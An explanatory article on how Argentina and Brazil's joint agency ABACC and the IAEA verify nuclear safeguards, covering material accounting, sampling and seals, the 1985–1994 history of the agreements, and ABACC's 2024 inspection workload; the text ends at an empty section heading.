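# ABACC and the IAEA in Argentina and Brazil: Two Verifiers for One Nuclear Agreement

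## What are nuclear safeguards, and who are the four parties?

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), a joint agency they created in 1991. To keep the results impartial, ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. According to a 2025 United Nations document, these reciprocal inspections have "no parallel in the world". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, also checks the plants in both countries.

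These inspectors apply safeguards, which are measures for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Diversion means removing material from its declared peaceful use for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors can't physically prevent diversion, but they can raise the chance of detecting it early. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims for credible assurance and whatever deterrence the risk of early detection provides.

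### Accounting for the material

Safeguards start as bookkeeping. A government declares its nuclear material, and that declared inventory is what inspectors check. Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones with boundaries that let people measure everything going in or out and take stock of what is inside. The operator keeps a running total on paper, the book inventory. Periodically, often once a year, the operator also measures everything actually on hand, the physical inventory. The gap between the two is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

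MUF = (starting physical inventory + receipts − shipments) − ending physical inventory

At most reactors, there should be no gap between the amount of uranium on record and the amount found, because the uranium sits in numbered fuel assemblies that can be counted. Operators of plants that handle uranium as loose powder, liquid or gas expect a gap, because every scale has some error and some uranium always sticks to pipes and filters. The inspector has to judge whether that gap is too big.

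Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium powder. Four percent of its uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that readily sustains a chain reaction. Its year looks like this:

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 10,000 |
| Receipts | + 50,000 |
| Shipments | − 47,960 |
| Book inventory at the end | 12,040 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 12,000 |
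| Material unaccounted for | 40 |

The missing 40 kg of uranium was probably not stolen. For plants that make uranium fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3 percent when the operator closes the balance. For the 50,000 kg that came in, that is a standard deviation of 150 kg. Inspectors usually set the alarm threshold at two or three standard deviations, here 300 or 450 kg, and 40 kg is well below either.

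### How much is enough for a bomb

Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how much material a bomb needs. The yardstick is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of one bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it is not the same thing as a critical mass. The IAEA pairs these amounts with estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming that everything else is ready:

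| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same ranges |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The unit can also describe whole stockpiles. In 2025, ABACC had 4,780 significant quantities under safeguards in the two countries. That total includes low-enriched uranium and the plutonium inside spent fuel, so it doesn't mean the countries were close to having 4,780 bombs.

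In the invented plant, one significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, is contained in 1,875 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent. A loss of that size is more than twelve standard deviations, too large to be explained as measurement error. Accounting detects such a loss less reliably in larger plants, even when the measurements are equally precise. If the plant were ten times larger, with the same 0.3 percent uncertainty, the standard deviation would grow to 1,500 kg while the significant quantity stayed the same. With the alarm line at two standard deviations, a diversion of one significant quantity over the year would trigger the alarm only about 23 percent of the time.

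There is a bolder way to cheat, which is to falsify the records. Say the plant's 12,000 kg sits in 200 drums of 60 kg each, and someone empties 32 of them (enough for one significant quantity) but leaves them on the list as full. The books now balance. The only way to discover the theft is to measure the drums, and measuring all 200 would take a long time, so inspectors pick a random sample. The IAEA's formula for its size is

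n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of drums, D is the number that a diverter would have to empty, and β is the chance of missing the theft that inspectors are willing to accept. With β at 5 percent, the answer is 18 drums. Less than a tenth of the stock is enough, provided that the operator can't predict which drums the inspectors will choose.

A careful diverter might instead take about 9 kg from every drum. Each drum in the sample would then be short by only about a sixth, which a quick radiation reading might not detect. So inspectors use a crude test on many drums to find empty ones, and slower, more exact measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

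### Between inspections

All this establishes what was in the plant on the day of the inspection. For the days in between, inspectors rely on containment and surveillance, meaning seals, cameras and similar devices that show whether anyone has moved material. A seal shows afterwards that something has been opened, but does little to prevent it. Inspectors needn't remeasure a store of measured drums if its seal is intact. A broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing, because seals can break by accident, so inspectors have to measure the drums again to find out. Where measuring again would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two devices, such as a seal and a camera on the same container. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals worldwide, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*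 (2026).

How often inspectors need to come depends on the conversion times in the table above. Discovering a theft of plutonium metal after six months would be of little use if the thief needed only ten days to convert it. Timely detection means finding a diversion while governments can still act on it, so inspectors need to check weapon-usable material more often than reactor fuel. They can fall behind schedule, as in November 2025, when the IAEA reported that its check of Iran's declared highly enriched uranium was overdue (IAEA 2025). An overdue check is not evidence of diversion, but the previous check provides less assurance as time passes.

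### Why enrichment plants are the sensitive ones

Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to a few percent for power reactors, but the same process can continue to weapons grade. A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the separation needed to get there. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms, and to go from 4 to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 167 more. Counting atoms is a rough measure of effort and ignores losses, but the conclusion holds.

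Uranium is also hard to account for at enrichment plants. They process it as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, so they have all the measurement problems of the powder plant. An operator could also feed in unrecorded uranium and take out unrecorded product without changing the declared balance, so inspectors have to check how the plant is running as well as what it holds. ABACC lists five enrichment plants under safeguards, two in Argentina and three in Brazil.

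Even a known nuclear plant causes alarm if inspectors can't enter it. In November 2026 the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but still had not let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Declared and undeclared material

The measures described so far mostly check whether declared material is still where it should be. Balances, samples and seals do this well, but they are of little help in determining whether a country has material or sites it never declared. Its accounts could balance to the gram while an undeclared centrifuge hall operated in another province. Inspectors would have no book inventory for the hall to check and wouldn't know where to look.

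The two questions overlap inside declared plants, where an operator might, for example, slip undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. Inspectors at least know which building to inspect. For a hidden site, they need other kinds of evidence, such as satellite images, trade records, or traces of uranium dust on surfaces, and often wider rights of access. Many states have granted such rights in a further agreement with the IAEA, the Additional Protocol.

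The IAEA answers the two questions separately when it reports its conclusions. In 2024, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. It drew the narrower conclusion because its evidence went no further, and it was not accusing those states of hiding anything. Sometimes the IAEA does have specific grounds for suspicion, as in Iran, where it has been pressing questions since 2019 about possible undeclared material and activities (IAEA 2025).

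### The four parties and the two treaties

Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities under verification at the end of 2024, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They include five power reactors, one of them still under construction. One of its two enrichment plants, at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, was among the first sites that Argentina and Brazil, until then nuclear rivals, showed each other in the 1980s.

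Brazil has 25 facilities on the same list, but they include three enrichment plants, where the harder inspection problems tend to arise. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Brazil has also long planned a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel would fall under special rules.

ABACC belongs equally to the two governments and has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. It runs the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), the shared rules for accounting for and controlling nuclear material in both countries. Its inspectors come from Argentina and Brazil, and its mandate covers only those two countries.

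The IAEA answers to many more states than ABACC does, and in June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. It had been inspecting nuclear plants for decades before ABACC existed, and governments elsewhere look to its conclusions to judge whether a country is keeping its promises.

The Bilateral Agreement is the treaty between Argentina and Brazil alone. They signed it in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991, and it took effect that December. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, each country promises to use its nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes, and not to test, make, acquire or possess nuclear weapons. The treaty also created ABACC to check that both countries keep this promise.

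The Quadripartite Agreement brought in the IAEA. All four parties signed it in Vienna on 13 December 1991, and it entered into force on 4 March 1994. Its opening articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), commit the two countries to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities. The IAEA must make its own measurements, and both it and ABACC must avoid needless duplication. At the time, neither country belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the global treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both joined later in the 1990s, and the IAEA's governing board accepted the existing agreement as meeting their new obligations.

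### Two inspectorates, one set of promises

In dual verification, two institutionally separate inspectorates check the same set of obligations. If one overlooks something, or is pressured to overlook it, the other may still catch it.

That hope depends on the two inspectorates not failing for the same reason. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for a single cause that makes two supposedly separate checks fail together. At the plant with 200 drums, for example, the diverter may have skimmed 9 kg from each. The two inspectorates have different staff and different employers, but both weigh the drums on the operator's scale. If that scale reads nearly a fifth too high, every drum appears to hold its full 60 kg, and the two reports agree but are both wrong. An accidental calibration error would be enough to cause this, and so might a shared camera with a blind spot or a shared laboratory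 with a faulty instrument.

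## Why did two rivals agree to inspect each other, and why did they bring in the IAEA?

Argentina first proposed mutual inspections to Brazil in 1985 as an alternative to inspection by the IAEA, and the two governments took another six years to accept both. They did not design the arrangement so that one inspectorate could catch what the other had missed.

### Two programmes outside the treaties

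Argentina and Brazil abstained when the United Nations General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member, which officials in Buenos Aires and Brasília thought discriminatory. For years, both governments also refused to fully apply the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. They let the IAEA inspect plants and fuel they had bought abroad, because the sellers insisted, but not what they built themselves. Both claimed the right to set off "peaceful" nuclear explosions for civil engineering, using devices that would effectively have been bombs.

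Their main quarrel in the 1970s, though, was over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River, 17 km upstream from the Argentine border, and Argentina objected. In 2012 a group of historians brought retired Argentine and Brazilian officials together for three days to discuss declassified documents from those years. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, published the transcript and their own reading of the archives. They count four failed attempts to draft a nuclear cooperation agreement between 1967 and 1979, three of them Brazilian. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, decided that nuclear talks had to wait until the dam dispute was over.

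Foreign suppliers were meanwhile becoming stricter. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, exporting countries began to coordinate limits on what they sold. Brazil signed a contract with West Germany in 1975 for eight power reactors and enrichment technology, and the United States pressed the Germans to hold back the sensitive parts. President Jimmy Carter's administration also suspended fuel supplies for a research reactor that Argentina was selling to Peru. A 1978 US law then blocked nuclear exports to countries that refused full-scope safeguards, under which the IAEA inspects all of a country's nuclear material, not just particular plants.

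Both governments responded by secretly learning to enrich uranium themselves. Argentina authorised its plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978. In 1979 Brazil started what became known as its parallel programme, in which the army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories. International inspectors had no access to Pilcaniyeu or the secret Brazilian sites.

### From the dam to the enrichment plants

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dam dispute in October 1979. Seven months later Brazil's military president, João Figueiredo, flew to Buenos Aires, becoming the first Brazilian head of state to visit since 1935. He and the Argentine dictator, Jorge Rafael Videla, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that did not provide for inspections. According to *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999), it covered joint research on power reactors, exchanges of nuclear material,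 uranium prospecting and fuel production.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. Its government had written to Figueiredo beforehand, and he sent his congratulations. The news surprised Brazilian officials but didn't alarm them much. A diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that there wasn't enough electricity to run the compressors on a significant scale.

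Argentina returned to civilian rule that December under an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. In May 1984 a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, unofficially suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. The Argentines agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in its government and had to withdraw the idea. Alfonsín went further in March 1985 and proposed bilateral safeguards. Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, turned him down. Sarney had been elected only as vice-president and took over when the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, died before taking office, so he had a weak mandate and still needed the army's goodwill.

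The two presidents met at the Iguaçu falls, on the border, in November 1985. The month before, Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín nevertheless asked to see the Itaipu dam, and he and Sarney went there together. In a joint declaration on 30 November, they committed both countries to purely peaceful nuclear programmes. The Argentines wanted the declaration to include the words "bilateral safeguards", but the Brazilians refused and offered a working group instead.

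Visits to the secret plants came next:

| Date | Visitor | Site |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Argentine nuclear officials | Brazilian navy's research on enrichment and reprocessing, São Paulo |
| July 1987 | President Sarney | Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, Argentina |
| April 1988 | President Alfonsín | Aramar enrichment plant at Iperó, Brazil |
| November 1988 | President Sarney | Ezeiza reprocessing plant, near Buenos Aires |

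Outsiders worried most about the reprocessing sites, because reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that technical visitors could generally go everywhere. The hosts withheld some details of how they made their equipment, which they regarded as industrial secrets.

Both countries elected new presidents in 1989, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil. On 28 November 1990 they signed a Declaration on Common Nuclear Policy at Foz do Iguaçu. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the declaration created the common accounting system, began reciprocal inspections and opened negotiations with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement. Two treaties followed in 1991. The Bilateral Agreement entered into force on 12 December, one day before the four parties signed the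 Quadripartite Agreement (Marzo 2004, *Regional Arrangements*).

### Was there an arms race?

Inspections ended one of the more dangerous contests of the Cold War if Argentina and Brazil had been racing to build bombs, but were an easier task if the two countries had not.

Many people at the time believed that Argentina and Brazil were in a nuclear arms race. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) reports that the CIA saw major incentives for both countries to build weapons. Some scholars still see the period as a race, including João Resende-Santos, who argues that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other's ambitions.

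They can cite evidence. Brazilian military planners thought Argentina was their most likely opponent in a conventional war. After the Indian test, Brazil's foreign minister told Geisel that Argentina had the will and the ability to do the same. In September 1985 a newspaper quoted the head of the Brazilian army in favour of building nuclear weapons. In August 1986 another paper, *Folha de São Paulo*, reported that the air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. In 1990 Brazil's science minister, José Goldemberg, revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page document with plans for a weapons programme.

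The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the two countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. The historians found little of the mutual fear that drives an arms race. Few Brazilian officers wanted a bomb, and those who did never persuaded the government. The Argentines knew that Brazil was trying to enrich uranium and mostly sympathised, having done the same thing for the same reasons. Neither country could enrich on an industrial scale. A CIA report of October 1983 found no evidence of a weapons programme in Brazil.

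Part of this case depends on the memories of retired diplomats, who have reasons to tell a happy story. Mallea and colleagues admit that their witnesses tended to describe the 1980s as smoother than the documents show. At the 2012 meeting, the Argentines remembered being puzzled by the Cachimbo shafts, but at a 1996 workshop in Israel nobody had disputed that the shafts caused serious concern. The documents do support the witnesses on the main point. Spektor found that senior Brazilians showed no urgency even when they considered the possibility of an Argentine bomb.

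The two countries did compete over technology. After Argentina's announcement in 1983, Brazil's nuclear establishment stepped up its own work on enrichment. "Former rivals" is a fair description of countries that competed over rivers, prestige and technical firsts, but it misleads if it suggests that they had been arming against each other. The inspections let both governments check what they already largely believed.

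Such beliefs can be too generous, and Argentina's goodwill led it to let a false explanation from Brazil pass. After the *Folha* story, Brazil gave Argentina an informal note saying the shafts were for storing nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that relations were good and that his side didn't ask for more. Spektor describes the site as a nuclear test facility, and the Brazilian government denied this until 1990.

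### What moved the two governments

Scholars have proposed several causes, and they conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different steps.

Cooperation began under military rule, so democracy, the best-known explanation, does not account for its start. Two military rulers settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. Brazil was still under military rule when its diplomats proposed renouncing nuclear explosions, and historians long overlooked the talks of those years, according to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*. But civilian presidents opened the secret plants, for their own reasons. Alfonsín wanted to restore Argentina's standing after its defeat in the 1982 Falklands War and to bring the armed forces under control. Sarney used the friendship with Argentina to assert his authority over Brazil's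 military. He invited Alfonsín to Brazil's enrichment plant against the advice of the head of the Brazilian nuclear commission, who feared the visit would lead to demands for more openness.

Resentment of outside controls better explains how the cooperation began. Both governments saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the exporters' restrictions as a way to keep them technologically backward, and Spektor describes their cooperation as a shared shield against that pressure. This explains why they drew closer in the same years that both were starting to enrich uranium in secret. But resentment alone doesn't explain the inspections, because two governments that only wanted to be left alone could have kept defending each other's secrecy, as they had for years.

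The idea of mutual inspections was partly American. In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to both capitals and argued that mutual inspections outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could calm suspicions abroad. The Brazilian foreign ministry rejected the idea at once. Argentine officials liked it and tried repeatedly over the following years to persuade Brazil. The plan was attractive for a government under pressure because it could show its plants to its neighbour without having to show them to the IAEA.

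Brazil was slower to agree partly because it was behind. In September 1987, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín before the public announcement that Brazil could now enrich uranium too. Ricupero later said it was "as if we had tied the game". His government had found it very hard to win over the Brazilian nuclear establishment while Argentina was ahead, and an agreement that preserved parity was easier to accept. Ornstein, on the Argentine side, also thought parity had made the talks much easier. Brazil's advance in a sensitive technology thus helped bring about the inspections, the opposite of what the arms-race theory would predict.

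American pressure had mixed effects. When Carter cut off the fuel for the reactor in Peru, Argentina responded by building Pilcaniyeu, one of the plants that later needed inspecting. Export controls worked better in the 1980s. Doyle reports that US diplomacy stopped some countries from supplying key components for the Ezeiza reprocessing plant, which Argentina never completed. Late in the decade, Germany, France and Britain began to insist on full-scope safeguards, which left fewer suppliers willing to sell without them. The United States also trained many Argentines and Brazilians in safeguards techniques before ABACC existed, and without that help the two countries could not have begun inspections so quickly.

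Doyle was summarising a 1998 workshop of officials and scholars from the three countries, most of whom thought the United States had only limited direct influence. The workshop was held to evaluate US policy, and its hosts included Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The participants' view carries some weight because such a meeting might have been expected to give Washington more credit.

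By the end of the decade both countries were also short of money. Inflation was out of control, and finance ministers saw nuclear programmes as a burden because they consumed public funds and put off foreign investors. Menem and Collor both won office on promises to repair the economy. Ornstein thought that Menem's foreign ministers sped up the nuclear negotiations because they badly wanted better relations with Washington. Trade between the two countries grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998. Some participants in the 1998 workshop saw this growth as proof of the benefits, but it is weak evidence because Argentina and Brazil had also created a common market in the meantime.

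Mallea and colleagues also cite personal trust as a reason, especially between Alfonsín and Sarney. The visit to the dam and the tours of the enrichment plants support this. But Menem and Collor concluded the agreement, and Ornstein described their relations as "pure and cold protocol". Friendship probably helped to start the cooperation. By 1990 the working groups, the visits and the habit of giving each other advance notice were well established, so Menem and Collor could build on them without being close.

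### Why inspecting each other was not enough

In October 1989 the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, brought Argentine and Brazilian officials together with foreign experts in Montevideo. Several people at Doyle's workshop believed this meeting had made clear to the two governments that a bilateral system would not be enough to get the export restrictions lifted, and that they would need full-scope safeguards under a multilateral body.

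Mallea and colleagues found that American officials had earlier come to think mutual inspections might be a sufficient guarantee, after seeing that hard pressure wasn't working. By the end of the 1980s, however, the main nuclear exporters had made IAEA safeguards a condition of supply. A system run only by Argentina and Brazil couldn't meet that condition, even if its inspectors were honest.

Outsiders also had reason to doubt that Argentina and Brazil would report each other. For two decades each had defended the other's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that neither had to face the pressure alone. If Argentine inspectors had found something wrong in Brazil, their government would have had to consider whether reporting it would cause a scandal that could damage both countries, whereas the IAEA had no such stake in the partnership.

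ABACC's secretariat opened in July 1992, seven months after the four parties had signed in Vienna, so the decision to bring in the IAEA was not a judgement on how well ABACC inspected.

Bringing in the IAEA extended its inspections, which other governments already relied on, from the imported plants to the home-built ones. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a Brazilian diplomat then posted in Canada, remembered that the deputy foreign minister there jumped in surprise when he told her Brazil would accept full-scope safeguards. The material rewards were smaller than some had hoped. Argentina soon signed new cooperation agreements with the United States, France and Canada, but Ornstein noted that none of them included sensitive technology. Castro Neves said that Brazil gained no better access to controlled goods.

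Argentina and Brazil kept a system of their own, rather than simply signing the IAEA's standard agreement, partly for political reasons. States usually accepted full-scope safeguards by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after two decades of denouncing it as unjust, neither government was ready to join, Brazil least of all. An agreement built on their own inspectorate let them accept the same kind of checks while staying outside the treaty. They had also spent years getting used to dealing with each other as equals, and participants in the 1998 workshop credited the mutual visits with breaking down suspicion. Handing all inspections over to the IAEA would have meant giving up that direct relationship.

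Argentina and Brazil wanted terms similar to those of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which had its own inspectors working alongside the IAEA. Ornstein remembered the negotiations as extremely hard. Mohamed ElBaradei, later the IAEA's director general, led them for the agency. The head of the Argentine delegation was in such a hurry to finish that he annoyed the Brazilians and even his own colleagues. One Brazilian delegate drew a cartoon of ElBaradei as a camel, with the Argentine delegation head on its back urging it along.

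The Treaty of Tlatelolco was easier to accept than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil had already ratified it, though without bringing it fully into force, and Mexico helped arrange amendments that the South Americans wanted. The agreement with the IAEA met the treaty's requirement for full-scope safeguards, and both countries brought Tlatelolco into force in May 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1995, but Brazil held out until 1998. Sebastião do Rego Barros, secretary-general of Brazil's foreign ministry at the time, said in 2012 that Brazilians were still asking why the government hadn't got something in return.

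## How does ABACC carry out its inspections?

ABACC, Argentina and Brazil's own inspectorate, is small. In 2024, twelve professional officers ran it from Rio de Janeiro with eleven administrative and support staff. About a hundred inspectors, all of whom have other jobs, carry out the inspections at the plants.

### The Commission and the Secretariat

A Commission with two members from each country governs ABACC. It approves the budget, appoints the professional staff, decides who may serve as an inspector and supervises the Secretariat, which does the daily work. These powers come from the Bilateral Agreement, published in Portuguese by FUNAG (1991), a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry. The treaty contains no voting rule and lets the Commission write its own. Unless those rules include a tie-breaker, neither country can outvote the other.

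The Commission usually meets three times a year. It can also ask the two governments to set up groups of experts, as it did in July 2005, when Brazil and the IAEA were negotiating how to inspect Brazil's commercial enrichment plant. According to NTI, Argentine and Brazilian specialists spent two days reviewing the inspection plan and found it sound. They suggested looking into a signal that would show whether the surveillance equipment was working, so inspectors could respond faster when it failed. By 2024, four power stations had links of this kind to ABACC's headquarters.

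Six of the Secretariat's officers are Argentine and six are Brazilian. The most senior officers from the two countries alternate each year as Secretary and deputy. Because the headquarters is in Brazil, the treaty gave the first turn as Secretary to an Argentine. The same two people can swap posts for years. Elena Maceiras was Secretary in 2021 with Marco Marzo as her deputy, and Marzo was Secretary in 2024. A Secretary who wanted to conceal an awkward finding about their own country would have to hide it from a deputy from the other country, who would soon be in charge of the files.

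The treaty requires the two governments to fund ABACC "equitably" but does not fix percentages. NTI's budget figures are old, but they suggest an equal split. The Commission approved a budget of up to $3,313,000 for 2007 and contributions of $1,681,250 from the two governments for 2008. The 2008 figure is probably what each government paid, since doubling it gives $3.36 million, close to the 2007 budget.

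Both governments also have to lend ABACC their technical expertise, so the agency depends on the countries it inspects for its money, its inspectors and much of its technical support. In *Messages from the Secretaries*, ABACC's leaders attribute its credibility both to its independence and to the two countries' political commitment and technical and economic support. That independence is hard to separate from the support, because even if the Secretariat is free to choose which drums to measure, either government could slow the measurements by withholding money or people.

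### Inspectors from the other side

Each government proposes inspectors, and the Commission puts those it accepts on a list. For each mission, the Secretariat picks inspectors from the list and calls them away from their jobs in the Argentine or Brazilian nuclear sector. According to ABACC's *Relatório Anual 2021* (2021), they count as agency staff during the mission. The treaty makes them answerable only to the Secretariat for that period, after which they return to their jobs.

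The treaty requires each inspector to inspect only the other country's facilities. An engineer from an Argentine fuel plant, for example, may spend a week inspecting a Brazilian one.

ABACC argues that people from the industry inspect more effectively, which is plausible. Someone who runs similar equipment in their own country has a good idea of how much uranium should stick to a filter, and can tell a reasonable excuse from a poor one. The crossing rule also gives inspectors a national motive to look hard. Brazil, for example, would have more to fear than most countries if Argentina were secretly building a bomb. But this motive may be weaker than it seems, because the two governments had never feared each other much.

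The same arrangement could also make inspectors lenient. Inspectors from each country know that colleagues from the other will inspect plants in theirs, perhaps including the one where they work. An inspector who presses a small discrepancy abroad might expect the same treatment at home, so both sides could find it more comfortable to overlook minor problems. ABACC's published reports contain no sign of such bargains, though a tacit one would be hard to detect from outside. One safeguard is that the Secretariat evaluates the inspectors' findings, and half of its officers come from the inspectors' own country.

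Using inspectors from industry also creates a risk of industrial espionage, since an inspector may work for a competitor of the plant under inspection. Brazil's foreign ministry stressed at the time that the Common System would preserve the technology both countries had developed. The treaty therefore bars everyone involved from revealing confidential information, even after they leave ABACC. Each country punishes offences by its own nationals under its own law, so Brazil would be responsible for punishing a Brazilian inspector who passed Argentine designs to a Brazilian laboratory, even though Brazil had benefited from the leak.

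ABACC's inspectors spend little of the year on inspections. In 2024 ABACC called up 27 of its 53 Brazilian inspectors and 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors, just over half of those on its list. The work took 156 inspector-days in Argentina and 387 in Brazil (an inspector-day is one inspector's work at a facility for one day). If those called up did all of this work, the Brazilians, who inspect in Argentina, averaged less than six days each, and the Argentines, who inspect in Brazil, averaged about fourteen.

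That is enough for checking seals or counting fuel assemblies, which trained people can do from written procedures. It is less suited to noticing slow changes at a plant over several years. The permanent officers partly make up for this because they see the reports from every mission.

ABACC also puts a lot of effort into training. In 2024 it held four courses and two workshops, with 51 participants in total. In October 2026, ten new Argentine inspectors took a five-day general course in Buenos Aires.

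### A year's work

ABACC starts by checking accounting reports. Argentina and Brazil send it three kinds for each material balance area. The first lists every change in the inventory over a period such as a month. The second, usually annual, lists everything the operator found when taking stock. The third compares the two to identify any material unaccounted for. ABACC processed 579 accounting reports in 2024 and carried out 95 audits at the plants.

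Facilities don't all get the same attention. Under the treaty's annex, the level of control depends on such things as how enriched the material is, how much of it there is, and how long it would take to convert. The year's visits in 2024 divided up like this:

| Activity in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of the physical inventory | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
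| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Design visits | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

The first three rows add up to 112 inspections. When an operator takes inventory, inspectors come to check the result. They also make interim inspections between inventories. Some of these are random and at short notice, which gives the operator little time to prepare. ABACC and the IAEA introduced these random inspections at both countries' fuel plants in 2008.

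Unannounced inspections give no warning. With advance notice, an operator running unrecorded uranium through an enrichment plant could restore everything before the inspectors arrived. The first unannounced inspection at Brazil's commercial enrichment plant took place in November 2006. ABACC's figures for 2024 list seventeen unannounced inspections, fifteen of them in Brazil. They don't show which plants were inspected, but Brazil's total probably reflects its three enrichment plants.

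On the 61 design visits, inspectors checked that plants matched the design information their governments had supplied. An extra pipe, for example, could let an operator draw off material where nobody measures it. Argentina had more of these visits, as might be expected with twice as many facilities.

Brazil nevertheless took up far more of the inspectors' time. Counting inspections and design visits together, the average visit used 4.7 inspector-days in Brazil and 1.7 in Argentina. Much of the difference came from the Angra 2 power station, where the operator moved spent fuel from the reactor site's pool into dry storage between April and September. ABACC had inspectors there almost continuously, because spent fuel is hard to measure again once it is inside a closed container and they needed to know what went in. ABACC's annual report gives two figures for the resulting rise in inspection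 effort over 2023, nearly 40 percent and 60 percent. Brazil's large share of the inspector-days in 2024 was therefore not a sign of special suspicion.

Inspectors made 1,581 measurements that year with portable instruments, which test material without damaging it. They took 49 samples of nuclear material for analysis in Argentine and Brazilian laboratories, and 56 samples to look for stray uranium particles. They applied 1,265 seals and used 47 ABACC cameras.

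At one enrichment plant, inspectors used a new sampling method for the first time in an inspection. The inspector traps some uranium hexafluoride gas on alumina pellets instead of carrying away a container of it. ABACC developed the technique, and ASTM International, an American standards body, certified it in 2019, five years before this inspection.

After each mission, the inspectors return to Rio to write their report. The Secretariat evaluates it and sends the result to the nuclear authority of the country they visited. Once a year, the Secretariat combines all the evaluations and draws a conclusion about both countries.

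The 2024 report contains two versions of that conclusion. The summary reports "no evidence of non-compliance" with the two countries' commitments, while the Secretary wrote in his foreword that both countries had complied with all the terms of the Bilateral Agreement. The summary's wording is more careful, because the treaty's annex requires inspectors to verify with a reasonable degree of certainty that nobody diverts material, and finding no violation does not establish that there was none.

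The agency's workload has changed slowly, as a comparison with 2021 and with ABACC's headline figures for 2025 shows:

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 107 | 112 | 119 |
| Inspectors on the list | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| ABACC's cameras | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 38 | 49 | 45 |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 4,226 | 4,655 | 4,780 |

There were 75 facilities in both 2021 and 2025. Between those years the stock of material grew by 13 percent and the number of inspections by 11 percent, while the number of inspectors barely changed. The 119 inspections in 2025 were within the range of earlier totals, as NTI lists 99 for 2010 and 123 for 2012.

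Inspector-days are harder to compare. ABACC counted 1,136 in 2021, but that total included work before and after inspections, so the figure of 543 for 2024 doesn't mean that effort halved.

### When something looks wrong

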